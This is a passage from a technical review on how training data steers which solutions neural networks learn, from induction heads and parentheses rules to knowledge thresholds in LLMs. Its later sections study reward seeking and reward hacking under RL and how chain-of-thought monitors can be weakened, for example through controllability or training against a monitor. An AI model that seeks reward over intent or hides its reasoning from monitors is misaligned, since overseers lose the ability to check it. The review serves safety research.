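apart from a constant factor. The researchers know which *dμ* they want and need to find *dh*. Because there are far more examples than quantities, many weightings would work, and patterning uses the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

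Any part of *dh* that is perpendicular to all the rows of χ makes the change larger without affecting the quantities. The smallest solution has no such part, so it must be a combination of the rows, *dh* = χᵀ*c*. Putting this into the equation gives χχᵀ*c* = *dμ*, and therefore

$$dh = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\,d\mu = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu$$

The matrix χ† is called the pseudoinverse. This form of it requires that no row is a combination of the others.

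For example, let the two quantities be the complexities of two solutions, N and EQ, and let there be three training examples:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility of N | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Susceptibility of EQ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Change in weight that favors N | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

To favor N, the researchers want its complexity to fall by 0.2 and EQ's to rise by 0.2. The matrix χχᵀ has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so *dh* = ¼χᵀ(−0.2, 0.2) = (−0.1, 0.1, 0). They therefore lower the first example's weight, raise the second's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. The third example would also keep its weight if it affected both solutions equally, for instance if the rows of χ were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). In general, when the two rows have the same sum of squares, the change in each example's weight is proportional to its susceptibility gap, χ^EQ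 − χ^N.

If the susceptibilities in the table were 0.2 instead of 2, the weights would have to change ten times as much. Weak responses also magnify measurement errors, because a response measured at half its true size doubles the calculated change. Good estimates of χ therefore don't guarantee good estimates of its pseudoinverse, a problem that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning in Practice*.

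### Promoting and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried to control a single circuit in a language model with three million parameters. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLPs, and was trained on text from the Pile, a public dataset. For each head, φ was the rise in loss when only that head's parameters varied. The matrix therefore had 16 rows, one per head, and a column for each token whose effect they measured.

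The researchers used principal component analysis to split the matrix into modes, rather than choosing a target for each head separately. Each mode pairs a pattern across the heads with a pattern across the tokens. If the target is the head pattern of one mode, the pseudoinverse gives the token pattern of the same mode, so the calculation only requires finding the right mode.

*Structural Inference* had found that the second mode pairs the induction circuit with repeated sequences. A rare biological term, for example, has strongly negative values from its second appearance on. The match isn't exact, because the mode also contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, and the circuit with the rest of the heads. The second mode is also a small part of the model's response to data. It accounted for 2.2% of the variance in the original model, compared with 95.8% for the first.

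Wang and Murfet then trained four new models with each of four weightings of the loss. They gave tokens with a value below −2 in this mode a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and kept a weight of 1 for tokens with a value above 0. For values between −2 and 0, the weight changed gradually from one to the other.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and their response to repeated sequences was about a tenth of its normal size. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and attended more strongly to the token they should copy. Models with the normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. The previous-token heads changed similarly.

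The new weights also had side effects. On ordinary text, the normally weighted model had the lowest loss and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. Suppressing the repeated tokens somewhat changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

These results show that the chosen tokens influence the circuit, but they don't show that researchers need susceptibilities to find those tokens. A network that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to copy. Marking every token that completes a repeated pair would take almost no compute, and Wang and Murfet did not compare their weighting with such a rule. Their measurements took about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one sample), around 500 times the compute needed to train the model.

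In two further experiments, the researchers edited the text by hand to check whether the structure that susceptibilities reveal depends on the data. On a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together, long runs of spaces form a distinct "fin". In a model trained on text without such runs, these tokens no longer formed a coherent group. When they replaced half of the closing braces with runs of 1 to 50 braces, a similar fin appeared for braces.

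### Two rules for parentheses

Choosing between two complete rules is harder than strengthening one circuit. For this, Wang and Murfet used a task and trained networks from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). The networks classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correct or incorrect, and two rules fit the training data. Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Nested also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones when reading from left to right.

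| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | correct | correct | training |
|(( | incorrect | incorrect | training |
| ))(( | correct | incorrect | testing only |

Half of the training strings satisfy both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfy neither. The out-of-distribution test contains 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting. A network that rejects all of them scores 100%, and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

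Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. They trained each setting with 15 combinations of starting parameters and data order. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the test strings, most fell into two clusters, one for each rule. A small third cluster accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks had one layer and no weight decay, and they can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect the rule is left over from early training, since many networks that ended up counting had passed through a similar stage.

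One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer networks. Weight decay favored the nesting rule in two-layer networks but the counting rule in the others. If weight decay favors simple solutions, then which rule is simpler must depend on the network. This is a reason to measure a rule's complexity in trained networks instead of judging it from the rule itself.

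Li and colleagues also tried to predict a network's rule without using the test strings. They looked for heads whose attention, on ordinary strings, separates positions where closing parentheses so far outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule. The researchers then forced all heads to attend evenly. Networks with heads that always attended to violations on the test strings became worse at rejecting those strings. Networks with a more common kind of head, whose target depends on the end of the string, became better at it, so a head can reliably indicate the nesting rule and still make the network worse at applying it.

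Wang and Murfet identified the rules by test accuracy alone and did not trace the circuits behind them. Their results therefore concern which rule a network's answers follow, and different networks may implement the same rule in different ways.

### Steering networks toward counting or nesting

They began with 30 of these networks, all with two or three layers, four heads per layer and the same weight decay. They measured each network's susceptibility to 1,024 training strings, then compared the average of the three networks with the highest test accuracy (about 91%) with the average of the three lowest (0% to 11%). The strings with the largest gaps were of two main kinds:

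- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as "()))". Extra weight on these strings should raise the complexity of the nesting rule.
- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two and in which the closing parentheses are ahead most of the time, such as "))()". Extra weight on these should raise the complexity of the counting rule.

Both examples contain one opening and three closing parentheses, so a network that only counts can treat them alike. For the nesting rule, the first is probably harder because nothing is wrong until the last two symbols. The counting and nesting rules both reject these strings, so adding more of them gives the network no direct evidence about which rule is right. Adding a string such as "))((" with its correct label would provide that evidence.

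The researchers generated new strings of each kind and used them to replace some of the other incorrect strings in the 200,000-string training set. One new data set contained two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings, and the other contained four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They estimated the local learning coefficients of 15 existing networks on each data set, then trained 100 new networks on each, with ten sets of starting parameters and ten data orders.

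| Training data | Coefficient of counting networks | Coefficient of nesting networks | Mean test accuracy of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With almost-nested strings | about the same | much higher | 0.004 |
| With almost-equal strings | lower | much lower | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with the almost-nested strings learned to count, even though the change affected less than a fifth of the data and added no example on which the rules disagree. The almost-equal strings led more networks to learn the nesting rule, but many still counted.

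Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to how rare the strings are. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 almost equal. A network trained on the original data has already seen many almost-equal strings, so adding more should have less effect. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two data sets also differ in the kind and number of added strings. A data set with equally rare strings and no susceptibility gap would help separate the effect of rarity from that of the gap.

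The researchers also applied only part of the calculated change. To favor nesting, the formula would raise the weight of almost-equal strings and lower that of almost-nested ones, as in the three-example case. They never combined the two changes, and instead of using the calculated weights, they described the selected strings in words and generated more of them. For the almost-equal data, they left out some correctly nested strings with slightly larger susceptibility gaps because they could see no clear pattern in them. The experiment therefore tests whether the susceptibility gap points in the right direction, but hardly tests the exact weights.

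### A coefficient that moved the wrong way

The almost-equal strings lowered the coefficient of all the networks, and lowered it most for those that nest. The plan was for them to raise the coefficient of the counting networks. The gap between the rules still changed in favor of nesting, so the retraining result was in the predicted direction.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear formula. A susceptibility is a slope, so its predictions are accurate only for very small changes, and Wang and Murfet replaced a large share of the incorrect strings.

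Another reason may be that the susceptibility keeps the original loss in φ. The coefficient on new data depends on which parameter settings the sampler visits and on the loss it averages over them, but the susceptibility captures only the first effect. Suppose new data double the loss in the one-parameter example from *w*² to 2*w*². The sampled settings move closer to zero and the average of the original loss halves, so the susceptibility is negative. But the coefficient for the new loss is still 1/2. A susceptibility can therefore have a clear sign even when the coefficient doesn't change, and *Structural Inference* describes it only as a kind of rate of change of the coefficient.

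A researcher who relied only on the prediction for the counting rule would have been wrong. Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients on the new data before retraining, which reveals such errors but requires already having networks with both solutions.

### Whether training follows the posterior

The argument for patterning concerns a Bayesian posterior, but ordinary training produces one network by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions with the highest posterior probability. They cite some theoretical and experimental support for this but call it a hypothesis.

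Their retraining results are consistent with the assumption but do not establish it. Almost-nested strings might also slow the learning of the nesting rule, so that the model learns counting first. Gibson and colleagues similarly influenced which circuit formed first by slowing a gradient.

With the original 200,000 training examples, a difference of 0.5 between the coefficients should make one rule about 450 times as probable as the other, if we ignore the smaller terms in the formula. Yet both rules were common among networks with the same design trained on the same data. Either the coefficients of the two rules are nearly equal, or training doesn't choose between solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

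*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that susceptibilities describe a posterior around the current parameters, not what happens when training continues, and that the method includes no test of whether the response is reproducible. The retrained networks partly address this, because they show how the new data affect real training. But the susceptibilities come from finished networks, while the new networks start from random parameters. Lee and colleagues found that the same example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another, so data weights that suit a finished solution may not suit the stage when the network first forms it. Wang and Murfet fixed the weights before training and left adjusting them during training to future work.

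### Knowing the solutions in advance

To calculate a susceptibility gap, researchers need a trained network for each solution and a way to tell which solution a network has. Li and colleagues had already produced both kinds of network by training hundreds of small ones, and a test that separates the two rules was easy to write. The induction experiment also began with a model that had the circuit. Researchers can't measure the coefficient for a mechanism that no available model has, and they can't decide which measurements to compare if they can't tell which models have it.

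Wang, Donoway and Murfet avoid the need for two solutions by using one trained model's losses on several sets of test questions as φ. They then calculate training-data weights that should raise some of these losses and lower others. This requires a test that exposes the unwanted behavior, but it doesn't require a model that is already free of it. Because the target is a pattern of answers, researchers have to check separately which mechanism produces it. The changes to the data weights were far too large for the linear formula to be reliable, so they use it only for the direction of the change and find a suitable strength by trial.

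## What carries over to large language models

Wang and Murfet used hundreds of small networks trained on the same designed data. Nobody can repeat a large language model's training that often, and natural text contains a vast number of overlapping tasks that nobody has counted. The evidence about models trained on such text is therefore less direct. Russin and colleagues found signs of both geometric and step-by-step answering in existing language models, and Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Two other studies each do half of a full test. One examines the internals of models without changing their training text, and the other changes the training text of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but measures only their answers.

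### Copying that depends on the tokens

Olsson and colleagues described induction heads as carrying out a rule that works for any tokens, while other researchers have argued that in-context learning is mostly recall of similar training text. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested both views on the whole Pythia family, including versions saved partway through training. They count an answer as memorized if the training data contained the same prompt and answer, or text with similar statistics of short token sequences. Their six tasks rely on stored knowledge to different degrees:

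| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Sequence copying | Continue a random sequence that occurred earlier in the prompt |
| Copying with gaps | The same, with different random tokens inserted into each occurrence |
| Word content | Work out which arbitrary label goes with sequences that contain a certain token |
| Word index | Copy the token at a certain position: after "red cup tree → cup" and "lamp six blue → six", complete "fish door hat →" with "door" |
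| Translation | Complete "cat → Katze, owl → Eule, dog →" with "Hund" |
| Counterfactual | If France and Japan swap capitals, France's is Tokyo and Japan's is Paris |

The first four tasks use random tokens, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the sequences. Translation requires stored knowledge as well as a pattern from the prompt. The last task requires the model to override what it learned in training, and the right answer never appears in the prompt.

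The models could detect and follow patterns in random tokens, which memorizing alone can't explain. But they did worse when the examples obscured the pattern's statistics or when the patterns consisted of rarer tokens, whereas a purely symbolic rule would work equally well for all tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing the training text but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

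The result for rare tokens has another possible explanation. Lazić and colleagues showed that tokens that never occur in training end up with nearly identical vectors. If this also happens to rare tokens to a lesser degree, a model could have a general copying rule and still fail because it confuses the tokens. The results for obscured patterns are harder to explain this way. In the task with gaps, for example, the token just before the answer is the same both times, so a gap shouldn't affect an ideal induction head.

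Performance on complex tasks improved gradually and predictably during training. On easy pattern tasks it seemed to jump, though perhaps only because the saved versions of the model were too far apart to show gradual improvement. The disadvantage of rare tokens tended to stabilize as training continued, and the gap between easier and harder versions of a task usually persisted.

The researchers also measured how many dimensions of the model's internal vectors carry the answer. This number rose as in-context learning in general developed, then fell and leveled off. Models that were better at in-context learning also tended to use the same dimensions for different tasks, as expected if the tasks shared a mechanism. However, knowing which dimensions carry the answer doesn't explain how the model finds it. Because Niu and colleagues didn't change the training text, they also can't say which of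 its properties produced this mixture of general and token-dependent behavior.

### Facts that need a minimum share of the data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) changed the training text by mixing biographies of invented people into ordinary web pages. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and its wording and sentence order varied each time it appeared. They trained models with the Pythia design on these mixtures and asked them to complete prompts such as "Mara Quill's birthplace is". A fact counted as memorized only if the answer was exactly right.

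With 320,000 biographies, models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing at shares of up to 30%, but 80% of the facts at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar thresholds. When the share was fixed, accuracy also jumped from near zero to more than 60% once models reached a certain size, and that size was smaller when the share was larger.

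More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still recalled almost nothing. In the image experiments of Chan and colleagues, by contrast, networks memorized the characters that occurred more often.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for a limited capacity. In a simplified version of their argument, let *r* be the biographies' share of the text and *M* the model's capacity. Each additional unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers the loss on them by a constant amount *c*, until the model has stored them all. A unit spent on web text lowers the loss there by *g*(*M*), which shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful regularities come first. Storing biographies pays only if

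$$r\,c > (1-r)\,g(M)$$

Suppose *c* is 1 and *g* is 0.5 for a small model. At a share of 30%, a unit of capacity is worth 0.30 for biographies and 0.35 for web text, so the model should store no biographies. At 40%, the values are 0.40 and 0.30, and it should start storing them. For a larger model with *g* = 0.1, the threshold falls from 33% to about 9%. If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size, as it roughly does in practice, the threshold should follow one too. Experiments with the biographies and with real facts from Wikipedia confirmed this.

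This is similar to the storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose for Markov chains, except that here the tasks also compete with everything else in the training text. The number of items still matters. Leaving out half the biographies while keeping their share of the training text the same makes each remaining one occur twice as often, which doubles *c* and lowers the small model's threshold from 33% to 20%. In experiments, models memorized more biographies in total after the researchers randomly removed some. Adding shorter versions of the same facts also helped.

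The argument assumes a fully trained model that makes the best use of its capacity, so it doesn't describe how training reaches that point. It may apply to skills as well as facts. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with calculations of the slope between two points. All coordinates were whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million questions, far too many for a small model to store one by one. The same kind of threshold appeared. But the researchers checked only the final answers, so the models' method is unknown.

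These thresholds make it risky to predict a large model's strategy from a small one. A small model may learn nothing from a data set that a larger model, trained on the same mixture, memorizes almost completely. Gu and colleagues warn against choosing data based on results from small models. Chen and colleagues' synthetic text, however, worked across several sizes of Pythia, possibly because repetition is so common in ordinary text that even a tiny model benefits from learning to copy.

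The composition of a mixture also affects when a model memorizes each part. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed language models through repeated passes over mixed data sets. The models memorized each part in a distinct burst, and in a consistent order. The researchers suggest that each part has its own patterns and that memorizing it depends on finding them. Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help with unseen data, while more complex ones did not. Where patterns were weak or absent, larger models sometimes memorized later than smaller ones.

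This need not conflict with the biography experiments, which show that larger models store more by the end of training but not that they store it sooner. But it makes memorizing and generalizing harder to separate, because if Panwar and colleagues are right, a model often memorizes text by first learning something general about it. Similarly, Du and colleagues' networks learned addition before they memorized wrong sums.

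### When variety favors an unwanted strategy

In many of the experiments with small networks, varied data led to a more general strategy, which was usually the one the researchers wanted. That may not hold for reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in the training of most current language models. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A task together with its grader is called an environment, and the choice of environments plays the role of the data distribution.

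Pretraining still matters, because RL mostly strengthens what a model already does some of the time. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL can lead a model to apply different strategies from its pretraining data to different problems. The paper therefore emphasizes the diversity of that data.

RL can also spread habits that the grader doesn't look for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, the part of the equation that describes selection is

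$$\Delta p \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,(\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}})$$

where *p* is the share of attempts with the trait and the two averages are the rewards with and without it. If attempts with a certain habit score 0.6 on average and the others 0.5, the habit spreads, even if it has nothing to do with the higher score. The estimates of Soubki and colleagues closely matched the changes they observed in language models trained with GRPO, a common RL method.

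Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied RL favors strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that reasons about what would score highly and acts accordingly, and a reward-hacking model as one that gets high scores in ways its designers didn't intend. A model can do either without the other. For example, a model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers writing code that only appears to pass a test, expects the grader to notice, and therefore solves the task properly. Its answers are the same as those of a model that never thinks about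 the grader, so training scores can't distinguish the two models, just as training accuracy couldn't distinguish counting from nesting.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates why variety could matter. Suppose each environment has a trick that works only there and initially occurs once for every 100 ordinary attempts. Reward seeking works everywhere but initially occurs only once for every 10,000. Both score equally well. If all of the training reinforced just one of them, its odds would increase by a factor of about 22,000, or *e*¹⁰.

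| Odds after training, relative to ordinary attempts | One environment | Ten environments |
|---|---|---|
| Local trick | 220 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 |
| Reward seeking | 2.2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

With ten environments, each trick gets a tenth of the training. Because growth is exponential, its odds increase by a factor of only *e*, or about 2.7, but reward seeking benefits from training in all ten environments. The induction heads studied by Kawata and colleagues benefited from varied filler lengths in the same way.

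*Physics of RL* works through an earlier toy model of this argument. In that model, reward seeking can dominate after training even if it is very unlikely at first, as long as the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required diversity by roughly the same factor.

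The argument requires that reward seeking occurs at least occasionally before RL, scores better than ordinary attempts, and carries over from one environment to the next, while the tricks do not carry over. It also requires total compute to stay fixed, because if developers add environments and train longer in proportion, the model practices each trick as much as before.

The step from general strategies to reward seeking is probably the most doubtful. Reading the instructions carefully and checking the result also help in almost every environment, and they are presumably much more common at the start. If the graders reward exactly what the developers want, reward seeking has no obvious advantage over these habits. It gains an advantage when graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate. The quality of the graders may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

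The evidence that RL produces reward seeking at all is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compares four stages of an RL run of o3 without safety training. The researchers trained each version on synthetic documents about what its grader likes and what someone else, such as its users, likes, then tested whose preferences it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Both studies compare models by how much RL they had, not by how varied it was, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

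### Three meanings of transparency

Researchers call a model transparent if they can identify its circuits, read its features or follow the reasoning it writes out. A change to the training data may make one of these easier but not the others.

In small networks, the data can make a circuit easier or harder to identify. For example, Gibson and colleagues' reduced circuit for recognizing Markov chains was no longer sufficient when the data contained more chains.

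In language models, Chen and colleagues used selected text to make induction heads form sooner, but a head that forms sooner isn't necessarily easier to study. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, artificial repetition seemed to make models rely less on their strongest induction heads, which would make the circuit harder to isolate. The results of Niu and colleagues suggest that copying works less well for rare tokens. If so, describing the circuit as a rule for arbitrary symbols is only approximately correct, even when its parts are easy to identify.

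A feature is a property, such as "a new paragraph starts here", that researchers can read from a model's internal activity. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few entries from a large dictionary. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one to follow language models through a short RL run on mathematics problems. The features that grew stronger as the reward rose mostly marked paragraph breaks, new lines, formatting and boundaries between reasoning steps. Accuracy improved greatly under strict scoring but only modestly under lenient scoring. The models had mainly learned to present their answers so that the grader could find them.

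Here the researchers used the features to see what training had changed, but they didn't try to make the features themselves more readable. Changing the data did something like that in the small graphs of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, where adding an edge from every node to itself made the geometry of the embeddings more regular. This may be hard to imitate in a language model if its geometry depends on patterns across much of the vocabulary, as the circular arrangement of the months does in word embeddings.

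It's also unclear how much improvement features need. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined the neurons of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of them seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa describes the idea that most neurons have one main function as a working hypothesis.

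The third kind of transparency concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to check this text for signs of harmful plans. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text (legibility) and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required (coverage). Neither guarantees that the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

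OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make monitoring less useful: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and changing the written reasoning on request, for instance by leaving out certain words, which it calls controllability. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. RL and training on model-generated data could both increase controllability. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

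The link with perplexity could be a problem for anyone who hopes to improve monitoring through better pretraining data. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity depend less on written reasoning. If so, any data that make a model better at predicting text may also reduce that dependence, whatever the data contain.

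Training data affects controllability, a model's ability to control its reasoning, more directly. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned open reasoning models on examples in which the reasoning follows instructions, and the models became better at controlling their reasoning on a separate test. RL has a less consistent effect. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability fell quickly in two families of open-weight models with more post-training, the stage that includes RL. METR later reported that RL can raise controllability, so the effect probably depends on what the RL rewards.

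Training data can also make models write out more of their reasoning. For example, Chang and colleagues trained small networks to state intermediate results. Stating a step makes it visible, which is closer to coverage than to faithfulness.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) made language models' reasoning more monitorable by changing the training objective instead of the data. They added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no labeled examples and no monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool a monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one through training to shorten it, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, including the third, where a change of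 data had reduced it.
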